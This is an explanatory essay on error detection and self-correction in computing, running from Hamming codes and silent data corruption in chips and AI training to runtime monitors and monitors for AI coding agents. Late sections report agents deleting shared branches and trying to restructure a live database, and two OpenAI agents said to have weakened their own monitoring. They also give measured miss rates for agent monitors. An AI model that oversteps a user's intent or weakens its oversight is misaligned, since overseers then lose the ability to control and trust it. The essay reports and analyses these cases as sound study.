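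If the closest codewords are at distance d, a decoder can correct any number of flips smaller than d/2. A decoder that only reports errors can detect up to d − 1 flips. With a code of distance 3, a decoder can therefore correct one flip or detect two, but it can't reliably do both.

### Working out which bit is wrong

In 1950, Richard Hamming introduced a code with distance 3 that adds three check bits to four bits of data, where tripling would add eight. He was working at Bell Telephone Laboratories and was fed up with a punched-card reader that kept making mistakes.

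Number the seven positions from 1 to 7. The check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4, and the data goes in 3, 5, 6 and 7. Every position is a sum of some of the numbers 1, 2 and 4 (for example, 6 is 2 + 4), and each check covers the positions whose sums include its number:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even. The data bits 1, 0, 1 and 1 go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Positions 3, 5 and 7 contain two 1s, so position 1 gets a 0. Positions 3, 6 and 7 contain three 1s, so position 2 gets a 1. Positions 5, 6 and 7 contain two 1s, so position 4 gets a 0. The stored word is 0110011.

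To decode a word, the decoder counts the 1s in each group again, adds up the numbers of the checks that come out odd, and flips the bit in that position:

| Word in memory | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 4 | Sum of odd checks | Word after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0110011 (undamaged) | even | even | even | 0 | 0110011 |
| 0110001 (bit 6 flipped) | even | odd | odd | 6 | 0110011 |
| 0110000 (bits 6 and 7 flipped) | odd | even | even | 1 | 1110000 |

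In the second row, checks 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 = 6. Only position 6 belongs to those two groups and not to the other, so the decoder flips bit 6 and restores the word.

In the third row, checks 2 and 4 each cover both damaged bits, so the two flips cancel out. Only check 1 fails, because it covers bit 7 but not bit 6. The decoder then flips bit 1, which was correct, so the word now has three errors. It passes every check, but its data is 1000 instead of 1011.

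The decoder can't detect this. Each of the 16 codewords has seven neighbours one flip away, and 16 × 8 is 128, the number of possible seven-bit strings. Every string that isn't a codeword is therefore one flip away from a codeword, and the decoder will always change it to that codeword. Engineers often add an eighth bit for the parity of the whole word. A single flip makes the total number of 1s odd. Two flips leave it even but cause some of the other checks to fail, so the decoder reports an error and doesn't change the word. Three flips make the total odd again, so the decoder treats them as a single flip and produces the wrong codeword.

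The reference here is the rule that each group must contain an even number of 1s, and the failed checks are the error signal. The rule doesn't specify what the data should be, so the code protects a mistyped phone number just as well as a correct one.

### Memory that gets a second look

Memory scrubbing turns decoding into a feedback loop. While the memory is idle, a piece of hardware called a scrubber reads through it, decodes each word, writes back the corrected version, and starts again when it reaches the end. Each round therefore checks the last round's corrections, whereas a single pass of the decoder acts on a word without measuring the result. If flips arrive one at a time, the scrubber can usually correct the first before a second damages the same word.

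Retransmission, which Jacobson's senders relied on, is also a feedback loop. The receiver only has to detect the damage and discard the packet. When the sender gets no acknowledgement in time, it sends the packet again.

In 2009 Bianca Schroeder and two colleagues published *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, a study of memory in most of Google's servers between January 2006 and June 2008. Each year, about a third of the machines and more than 8% of the memory modules had at least one error the hardware could correct. About 1.3% of machines a year had an error the hardware could not correct, and Google then shut down the machine and replaced the module.

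Some of the servers used the eight-bit scheme described above, scaled up to longer words. Others used a stronger code called chipkill, which can correct up to four adjacent bits and so cope with the loss of a whole memory chip of a certain type. Two of the server designs with the weaker code were 3 to 6 times as likely to have an uncorrectable error as two of the designs with chipkill. The researchers suspected that the codes explained the difference, though they couldn't be certain. The weaker designs had the higher error rate despite having scrubbers, which typically checked a gigabyte every 45 minutes.

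Schroeder and her colleagues concluded that physical defects caused most of the memory errors in their study. Earlier researchers had suspected that most were random flips that left no damage. But the worst fifth of the modules with errors accounted for more than 94% of the errors, and random flips wouldn't keep hitting the same modules. A scrubber can write the right value to a defective cell, but the cell may well be wrong again at the next reading. The clean-up program that put the same files back every night had the same problem, and in both cases someone has to fix the cause.

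### Processors that miscalculate

Codes in memory protect a number only after the computer stores it. If the processor adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, the memory will store the 5 with valid check bits.

*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google was finding a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines. A core is one of the separate processors on a chip, and a mercurial one occasionally computes the wrong answer even though it passed the manufacturer's tests. Often the program doesn't crash and no warning appears, which engineers call silent data corruption. The defect may affect only one part of the core, so a small change to a program can make that program much more or less reliable on the same chip.

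Turing would have called these errors of functioning, and they are exceptions to the execution claim. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 1,000 in every million of Google's chips have a manufacturing defect that can silently corrupt data. Across 11 kinds of machine, the figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, with no clear improvement in newer generations. Tests don't find every bad chip, so these are lower bounds. Meta (2025) gives about the same rate, one fault per thousand devices, and compares it with one per million for random bit flips.

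A defective chip rarely produces a wrong output. In Google's tests, the median rate among processors known to be defective was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. But a company with 100,000 chips would have about 100 defective ones. If they all failed at the median rate, the company would get about two wrong outputs a day, with nothing to indicate which outputs were wrong.

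Defective chips are also hard to catch. For one common type of server, Mitra and colleagues found that a few days of testing before the machines went into use caught only 12% of the defective chips. Later tests caught another 29%, and checks that programmers had built into important services caught 10%. Google found the remaining half or so by investigating suspicious events. When it sent chips back to their makers for analysis, the makers found no fault in 36% of them. David Bacon of Google writes that the company's Spanner database detects or prevents silent corruption several times a week, but that some errors still get past it.

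### Doing the same sum twice

The problem is worse in AI training. A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts a little at each step. Thousands of chips work on this one calculation for weeks and exchange results at every step, so if one chip gets a number wrong, the mistake can spread to all the others.

Corruption may not show up in the most obvious thing to watch, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the loss can stay similar while corruption makes the weights drift from their proper values. In *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), Zheng, Wang and colleagues report an experiment at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, in which they altered a tenth of the values in the calculation by up to 10%. At first this changed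 the loss by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

Simple codes are a poor match for these errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of permanent faults in a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind used for training. When bits flipped, only one bit flipped in less than 40% of cases. Only about 1% of corrupted results were infinite or not numbers, which would have been easy to spot.

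Engineers can check a training step by running it again and comparing the results, because nobody knows the right result in advance. According to the execution claim, the same code, inputs and stored state must give the same result. If two runs differ, either some input differed or the hardware made an error.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes software used to train the Gemini 2.5 models that immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums, short summaries of the data, from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of the steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption, or about one corrupted step in 6,700. Most of the repeats were false alarms, but each took little time, and the software helped find faulty machines in a few minutes, when in earlier large runs this could take many hours.

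The comparison works only if healthy machines agree to the last bit, and normally they don't. Computers round off fractions, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the answer. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). In a big cluster, the order can depend on how the network is connected. Zheng and colleagues had to keep the order of the sums constant and make every random choice repeatable. This barely affected the speed of training and cut debugging time by 70%.

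One of their cases shows what engineers face without such a test. They started ten training runs from the same saved state, and the loss suddenly shot up in six of them, not always at the same step. The cause was a defective GPU, whereas a bug in the code would normally have made the runs fail at the same step every time.

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 such GPUs. Standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, and error counts from the memory's error-correcting codes were unrelated to the faults. When engineers repeated the calculation that had first raised the alarm, the failure rate ranged from every repeat on some GPUs to one in 100 million. Even at one in 10,000, finding a single defective GPU by repetition alone would take about as much computing as training three models.

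Their system therefore gives two halves of the cluster the same data, compares summaries of the results at a few points, and removes the group of chips where the results differ. Training can resume while engineers look for the faulty chip. These comparisons slow training by about 3%. Checking after every operation would make training take nearly eight times as long. On two of the GPUs, the extra checking also disturbed the calculation enough to make the errors rarer.

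Other researchers are trying to correct errors with less computation. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) look for harmful changes to the weights and recompute only the latest step when they find one. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) use several measures, including recomputing a part of the model where errors do lasting damage, and report a slowdown of 1.65% to 6.76%. Both groups tested their methods on models with at most about 1.3 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

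### A ring that recovers from anything

Repeating a step requires an undamaged state to start from. In the early 1970s the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wondered whether a group of machines could recover without one. In *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (1974), he calls a system self-stabilising if it is certain to reach a legitimate state after a finite number of moves, whatever state it starts in and whichever permitted moves it makes. Once there, it stays in legitimate states.

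The difficulty is that each machine can see only itself and its neighbours. Suppose that three machines in a ring share a printer that only one may use at a time. Each stores a number, 0, 1 or 2, and a machine has its turn at the printer when its rule permits it to move:

- Machine 0 may move when its number equals machine 2's. It then adds 1 to its number, or goes back to 0 if it was at 2.
- Machine 1 may move when its number differs from machine 0's. It then copies machine 0's number.
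- Machine 2 may move when its number differs from machine 1's. It then copies machine 1's number.

A state is legitimate if exactly one machine may move. Starting from (0,0,0), only machine 0 may move, which gives (1,0,0). Then only machine 1 may move, which gives (1,1,0), and then only machine 2, which gives (1,1,1). The turn has now gone round the ring and is back with machine 0.

Suppose a fault changes the numbers to (0,1,0). Machine 0 matches machine 2, and each of the others differs from the machine before it, so all three may move. If machine 2 moves first, it copies the 1, which gives (0,1,1), and only machine 1 may move. Machine 1 then copies the 0 from machine 0, machine 2 copies it from machine 1, and the ring is back at (0,0,0).

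The ring has only 27 possible states, so it is easy to check them all. In 15 of them exactly one machine may move. The other 12 lead to one of those 15 in at most two moves, whichever machine goes first.

Larger rings need a proof. Take n machines with at least n possible numbers. Some machine can always move, because if none of the copying machines can, all the numbers are equal and machine 0 can. The copying machines can't keep moving forever on their own, because they eventually run out of differences to copy. Machine 0 then has to move, so it keeps moving and goes through all the numbers.

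The other n − 1 machines can't hold all n numbers between them, so at least one number is missing. Copying never creates a new number, so when machine 0 reaches the missing one, no other machine has it. Machine 0 can't move again until the last machine has that number too, and the number can get there only by passing through every machine in between. By then all the machines hold the same number, only machine 0 may move, and from there the turn goes round the ring as it should.

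Dijkstra left his proofs out of the 1974 paper. An earlier manuscript, Dijkstra (1973), *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control*, has a proof that needs one number fewer, so a ring of three would work with just 0 and 1. He had spent months alternating between looking for a solution and trying to prove that none existed. His crucial discovery was that the machines can't in general all be identical. If four identical machines held 0, 1, 0, 1, opposite machines could always make the same moves one after the other, and the tie would never break. In his ring, machine 0 breaks the tie because it differs from the others.

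Unlike the thermostat, the ring has no part that compares the whole system with a target. No machine counts how many machines may move, and machine 1 does the same thing when it repairs the ring as when it passes on the turn. *Dijkstra's stabilizing token ring algorithm* (2015), a blog post, points out that this approach saves the designer from dealing with faults case by case. Any combination of faults leaves the machines in some state, and the rules work from every state.

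The ring recovers only if it has the right rules. The proof assumes that faults can change any of the numbers but none of the instructions. If a fault stops machine 1 from ever copying, the ring gets stuck at (0,1,1), where only machine 1 may move. Faults also have to stop long enough for the ring to recover. Until it does, two or three machines may use the printer at once, and the ring's recovery won't fix any pages they mix up.

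### Restarts and saved states

Most software has no such proof, and engineers rely on cruder methods. The crudest is to restart the program, which discards its current state and loads a fresh copy of its code from the disk. If the copy on the disk is good, restarting also repairs damage to the instructions in memory, which Dijkstra's proof does not cover.

In Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone equipment, programmers usually leave restarts to a supervisor, a process that starts other processes and restarts them if they crash. A supervisor attempts only a limited number of restarts within a given time. If it reaches the limit, it shuts down and leaves the problem to the supervisor above it.

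The limit is there because the same state and the same inputs lead to the same result. A restart helps if the crash came from a passing hardware fault, unlucky timing or a state that had gradually gone wrong. It doesn't help if the program has a bug and the item that triggers it is still first in the queue, because the program will pick up that item and crash again.

A restart also loses all the work done so far, so long-running programs save checkpoints, which are copies of their state they can return to. If a save takes c minutes, the program saves every T minutes, and failures come F minutes apart on average, saving takes about c/T of the time. Each failure destroys half an interval's work on average, which loses another T/(2F) of the time. The total is smallest when these two fractions are equal, at T = √(2cF). Zheng and colleagues cite a Meta training run on 16,000 GPUs in which hardware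 failed about every 2.78 hours, or 167 minutes. If a save took half a minute, the best interval would be about 13 minutes, and the run would still lose nearly 8% of its time, plus the time spent restarting.

Restarts can be slow if the program has to wait for healthy machines. In the Gemini 2.5 run, hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. Google's software dropped the failed group of chips and continued at about 97% of full speed, losing tens of seconds each time instead of ten minutes or more. Meta keeps spare chips to replace those that fail. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing The Register, reported in October 2026 that more than 11% of the AI chips in Meta's Prometheus cluster had failed or were idle spares.

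Silent corruption undermines checkpoints because a program can save a corrupted state without detecting the error. By the time anyone notices, the latest checkpoint may contain the error, and restoring it would bring the error back. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault that shows up in one step in 10,000 can spoil ten or more checkpoints before engineers see it, in which case keeping only the latest three leaves no clean checkpoint to restore.

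### Desired state and observed state

Systems that run many programs on many machines often use a reconciliation loop, which repeatedly compares a description of how things should be with how they are. Kubernetes, a widely used system of this kind, has many such loops. One of them keeps the right number of copies of a program running, roughly like this:

1. Read how many copies there should be.
2. Count how many there are.
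3. Start or stop copies to make up the difference.
4. Wait for a change or for a set time, and go back to line 1.

The loop works like a thermostat, except that it counts running copies instead of measuring temperature. It does the same thing whether a copy crashed, a machine lost power or somebody stopped the wrong program by mistake. Because it makes a fresh count each time, a lost crash report causes at most a delay. A program that started a replacement only when it received a crash report would stay one copy short for ever if a report went missing. Dijkstra's ring also works from the present state and needs no record of how things went wrong. Amazon's account of its 2025 outage mentions no loop that compared the empty directory entry with the addresses it should have contained.

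A reconciliation loop depends on line 1. If a flipped bit turns a stored 3 into a 2, an error-correcting code can restore the 3 before the loop reads it. But if an operator types 0 instead of 3, the computer stores the 0 with valid check bits, and the loop shuts down all three healthy copies and any that someone later starts by hand.

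## What can a program detect about its own behaviour while it runs?

A reconciliation loop checks only the present state of a system, so it misses errors that don't show up in any single state. For example, closing a file and writing to it are each harmless alone, but writing to it after closing it is an error. A runtime monitor can catch such errors because it tracks the program's actions as they happen, and reports or acts when the program breaks a stated rule.

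### Assertions and watchdogs

The simplest monitor is an assertion, a line of code stating a condition that should be true whenever the program reaches that line. If the condition is false, the program usually stops with an error message. The clean-up program that deleted its author's thesis needed only one assertion, that the folder's name isn't blank, placed before it listed any files.

An assertion can check the exact values of the program's variables, but only if the program reaches it. A program stuck in an endless loop never reaches its next assertion. Engineers cover that case with a watchdog timer, a countdown, often on separate hardware, that the program has to reset regularly. If the countdown reaches zero, the watchdog restarts the computer.

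A watchdog receives only resets from the program, so a program that computes nonsense but sends resets on time will never set it off. The time limit is also a compromise, because a long limit delays the restart of a stuck program and a short one restarts programs that are only busy, which is roughly what the gaming company's cluster manager did to its servers.

### From a written rule to a small machine

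A programmer could enforce the rule about closed files with assertions, by recording each closure and checking the record before every write, but in a large program someone will forget to add the check before one of the writes. Runtime verification instead generates the monitor from the rule itself. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) describes a method in which the engineer writes the rule in a formal logic of time and a tool translates it into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states, like Turing's three-position wheel. The automaton then receives each relevant action of the program as an event.

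For one file, the automaton needs three states:

- Open: a write changes nothing, and a close leads to Closed.
- Closed: reopening the file leads back to Open, and a write leads to Broken.
- Broken: no event leads out of this state.

The automaton keeps no history apart from its current state, so it takes up very little memory however long the program runs.

Bauer and colleagues give a monitor three possible verdicts. The verdict is false if no continuation of the run could satisfy the rule, and true if every continuation would. Otherwise it is inconclusive, or not yet known. Here are three rules applied to the same run:

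| Time | Event | Never write to a file after closing it | Every request is eventually answered | Every request is answered within five seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Program opens a file | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |
| 1 s | A request arrives | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |
| 3 s | Program closes the file | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |
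| Just after 6 s | Still no answer | not yet known | not yet known | false |
| 8 s | Program answers | not yet known | not yet known | false |
| 9 s | Program writes to the file | false | not yet known | false |

The verdict on "eventually answered" would stay "not yet known" however long the table was, because a waiting request may still be answered, and a later one may never be. *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly*, by the same three researchers, helps a little by splitting "not yet known" into "possibly true" and "possibly false". On that scale, the rule is possibly false from second 1 to second 8, while a request is outstanding, and possibly true before and after. An engineer who sees "possibly false" for a week can reasonably conclude that no answer is coming, though the verdict doesn't prove it.

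While the program is still able to run, it could break the rule about closed files, so a check can detect a violation but can't confirm that the rule will always hold. Some other rules can be confirmed during the run. For example, once the program has loaded its settings without deleting anything, it can no longer break the rule "Delete nothing before loading the settings".

A monitor needs a clock to check the five-second rule on time, and it must treat the passing of time as an event. The program did nothing at second 6, so a monitor that received only the program's actions would have found the violation two seconds late, or never if the program had hung. A watchdog is a monitor that checks one such rule, that the program must reset the countdown before it runs out.

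### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

If every step of a program has to pass through a monitor first, the monitor can halt the program just before a step that would break a rule, such as a forbidden write. This is better than reporting the violation afterwards. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce this way if it sees only the steps of the current run and can only halt the program.

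He showed that all such rules are safety properties. A run breaks a safety property at a definite point, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. The rules are limited in this way partly because the monitor sees only one run, so it can't enforce a rule that compares several. For example, whether a password affects what a program prints depends on what the program would have printed with a different password. The monitor also can't see what the program will do later, so it can't allow a bad beginning on the chance that the program will correct it. And it has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, which excludes rules such as "every request is eventually answered".

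The reverse doesn't hold, because a monitor can't enforce every safety property by halting. The five-second rule is a safety property, and the monitor in the table detected the violation at once, but stopping the program at second 5 would not have prevented it, because time would still have passed. If the rule allowed 5,000 program steps instead of five seconds, halting would work, because a stopped program takes no more steps, though the customer would still have no answer. Schneider makes the same point with a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver. To enforce a rule that requires an action, a monitor must be able to insert actions of its own.

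Enforcement also depends on how well the events match the rule. One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. A large program may have many ways of sending a message, and if the definition of "send" omits one, the automaton never receives that event. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions) had weakened their own monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

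### Checking in advance and checking now

It would be better still to know before a program starts that it will never write to a closed file, but no method can determine this for every program. In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs compute, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it does.

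Rice's theorem builds on Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose such a procedure, H, existed. Someone could then write a program that applies H to its own code, then runs forever if H predicts that it will stop and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H would be wrong about that program, so no such procedure can exist.

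The same reasoning covers the file rule. Take any program P that uses no files, and build a program Q that does this:

1. Run P.
2. If P stops, open a file, close it and write to it.

Q breaks the file rule if and only if P stops. A checker that could always tell in advance whether a program will break the rule could therefore also tell whether any given P stops, and Turing showed that no checker can do this for every program.

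The theorem still allows partial success. A checker can be right about many programs if it may answer "don't know" about the rest, and a programmer can often prove that one particular program obeys a rule. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that the receiving computer checks before running the program. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. If memory is finite, a checker could in principle go through every state, but even the Manchester computer of 1950 had far too many states for that to be practical.

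A monitor checks Q as it runs, so it doesn't have to predict whether P stops. While P runs, the verdict is "not yet known", and if Q reaches the forbidden write, the monitor detects it then. Bauer and colleagues explain that checking a program in advance means examining all its possible runs, whereas a monitor examines only the current one. Monitoring usually takes far less computation and works even when nobody can inspect the program's code, but it gives no assurance about later runs.

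Rice's theorem is therefore a good argument against the foresight claim, because no general method can work out in advance what a program will do. It does not support the no-correction claim.

### After the alarm

Halting is a good response where stopping is safe. Swedish State Railways controlled signals around Gothenburg with two separately written programs and turned the lights red if their results differed, according to Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but the Airbus A310 could still fly and land by backup procedures after a lasting disagreement between two programs disconnected the system that moved the slats and flaps on its wings.

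Other arrangements keep the program going. In the 1970s Brian Randell and colleagues at Newcastle University developed the recovery block, which works like this:

1. Save the current state.
2. Run the main version of the code.
3. Apply an acceptance test to the result. If it passes, continue with the rest of the program.
4. If it fails, restore the saved state, run a different version and test again.
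5. If every version fails, report the failure to the larger program.

Unlike a supervisor's restart, a recovery block can get round a bug in the code, provided that the alternative version doesn't share it.

How many of its own errors a program can detect depends largely on its acceptance test. Suppose a program should sort the list 3, 1, 2. A test that only checks for ascending order would accept 1, 1, 1. A test that also checks the length and sum of the list would reject 1, 1, 1 but accept 2, 2, 2. A complete test would also check that every number occurs as often as it did in the original list, which takes more computation. For many tasks, nobody has a complete test that takes less computation than doing the task again.

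The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, applies a similar idea to machines that move. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, thoroughly verified one stands by. A switch transfers control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller couldn't recover it.

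Suppose a vehicle is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and the simple controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is v²/(2a), or 40 metres. But the switch checks ten times a second, and the complex controller might accelerate before the next check. If it can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the vehicle could cover about 2 metres in that tenth of a second and reach 20.3 metres per second. It would then need another 41.2 metres to stop, so the switch has to act if the wall is less than about 43.2 metres away. A monitor that only checked whether the vehicle had hit the wall would detect the collision too late to prevent it.

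With Simplex, engineers don't have to know why the complex controller is driving at the wall, so the design is attractive for learned controllers, such as neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to verify. But the switching distance has to be based on correct physics. On a wet road that allows only half the braking, the vehicle needs 80 metres to stop, so a switch set to 43.2 metres will transfer control to the brake too late to stop the vehicle before the wall.

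### Monitors for AI agents

The standard a monitor should check behaviour against is harder to define for AI agents. Agents that write software run commands, edit files and use their owners' passwords, and the rule people most want them to obey is to do what the user meant and no more. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, keeps a log of incidents in which its agents took initiatives the user had not intended. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on a program, from a shared server. In another, an agent tried to restructure a live database.

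Nobody can write "what the user meant" as an automaton. The older safeguard was to ask the user to approve each action, which is tiresome. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now has an auto mode in which a classifier model decides which actions to allow or block. In August 2026, Anthropic made this mode the default for several kinds of subscription (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

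The classifier works in two stages. In Anthropic's tests, as summarised by the blog gu-log (2026), the first stage alone missed 6.6% of real overeager actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4%, or from 850 to 40 in every 10,000 ordinary actions, but raised the share of overeager actions missed to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

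When dangerous actions are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocked actions are harmless. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the classifier will block about 40 harmless actions for every dangerous one it has a chance to catch.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review* describes a harder test, which used 128 scenarios built from routine jobs such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. The testers varied how precisely the user had specified the target, how much damage a mistake would do and how risky the job was. Claude Code produced 253 actions, and the classifier system let through 115 of the 142 that it should have blocked. The published rates imply that 51 of those 115 never reached the classifier, because earlier rules had allowed them. This is another case of Schneider's problem of the missing event. The scenarios were deliberately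 ambiguous, so the result doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking, and the labels could be wrong where permission was unclear.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a second agent reviews actions that would take it outside. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*, the reviewer receives the proposed action, the user's original intent, the state of the system and a security policy. It rates the risk and can approve the action, deny it or pass it to a person. OpenAI measured false alarms on real actions that users had approved. It measured detection on synthetic cases because its ordinary traffic contained too few dangerous actions.

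| Monitor | What it had to catch | Missed | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier | Real overeager actions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 | gu-log |
| Anthropic's classifier | Synthetic data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | not given | gu-log |
| Anthropic's whole system | Actions under ambiguous permissions | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 | BestHub |
| OpenAI's reviewer | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | 0.9% | Vaughan, OpenAI |

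Each test used different actions and a different definition of overeager, so the rows aren't a ranking. The range within Anthropic's rows is more informative, because much the same system misses anywhere from one case in eighteen to four in five, depending on how clearly the bad actions differ from the good ones.

OpenAI also has a monitor that reviews its internal coding agents' work afterwards. In five months it covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. It flagged every case that employees had separately reported. That is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out any case that both the employees and the monitor missed.

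### Does the checker fail when the program does?

An agent's monitor is usually a language model too, and often comes from the same company. If both misread an instruction in the same way, the monitor will approve the mistake. The same problem can affect any program that checks another for errors.

Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 1,000 runs. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million runs. But if a tenth of one version's failures coincide with failures of the other, they fail together once in 10,000 runs, a hundred times as often. In general, the rate of undetected errors is the program's error rate multiplied by the share of those errors that the checker misses. A checker can miss a large share of them even if its overall accuracy is excellent.

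Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They were investigating N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority result. Twenty-seven students at two American universities, working separately, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

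Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. According to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes came from geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons give the same result in exact arithmetic, but not always after rounding. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and that different people get the same parts wrong.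 They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to clean up.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it. They had originally concluded only that the method might still work but may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the reliability the most critical systems need. If a system is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, a single copy would have to run for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

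Forty years later, AI has made it easy to write many versions. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

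Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), that circle has a radius of 13, although a circle of radius 5 can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages, and changing the agent didn't reliably prevent it.

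Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Of the single programs, 56% never failed, compared with 68% of the trios. But if two programs in a trio made the same mistake about the circle, the majority result was wrong too.

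All the versions in such a system also share any errors in the specification. In *Conscientious Software*, Gabriel and Goldman write that many failures at Tandem Computers, a company that built machines to survive faults, came from faulty specifications.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, had two identical units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one as a backup, both running the same software. About 37 seconds into the flight, the software tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, but the number was larger than the maximum of 32,767. The conversion had never failed on Ariane 4, whose early flight path produced much lower horizontal speeds.

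According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the software detected the error, reported the fault and shut the processor down, as its specification required. The backup unit had done the same during the previous 72-millisecond cycle. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

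The designers had prepared for what Turing called an error of functioning, but this was an error of conclusion. If a random fault breaks one unit, it makes sense to shut it down and switch to the other. Here neither unit was broken, and the Board wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". The failed calculation served no purpose after lift-off. If the software had ignored the error and kept sending its best estimate of the rocket's position, the flight could have continued.

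Boeing's 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle at which its wings meet the air. A program called MCAS pushed the nose down when that angle seemed too steep, but it relied on only one sensor at a time, although the other was available for comparison. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In the first crash, the two sensors had disagreed by about 21 degrees.

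The revised software on the Boeing 737 MAX compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and switches MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The difference shows that something is wrong but not which reading is correct, just as a parity bit can reveal an error without locating it, so the pilots have to fly without MCAS. If ice held both sensors at the same wrong angle, the comparison would not detect the error.

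## Is learning a form of self-correction?

The revised software on the 737 MAX compares its two sensors the same way on every flight, however often they disagree. A learning program also measures an error, but it responds by changing how it behaves next time. This is self-correction during training, but most AI models finish training before the public starts using them.

### Gradient descent as a controller

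Suppose that a program estimates taxi fares by multiplying the distance in kilometres by a single weight, w. Its training data is one trip of 2 kilometres that cost £6. Training repeats four steps:

1. Predict the fare, which is 2w.
2. Measure the loss, here half the square of the difference between the prediction and the real fare.
3. Work out the gradient, which is how fast the loss rises as w increases.
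4. Multiply the gradient by a step size, s, and subtract the result from w.

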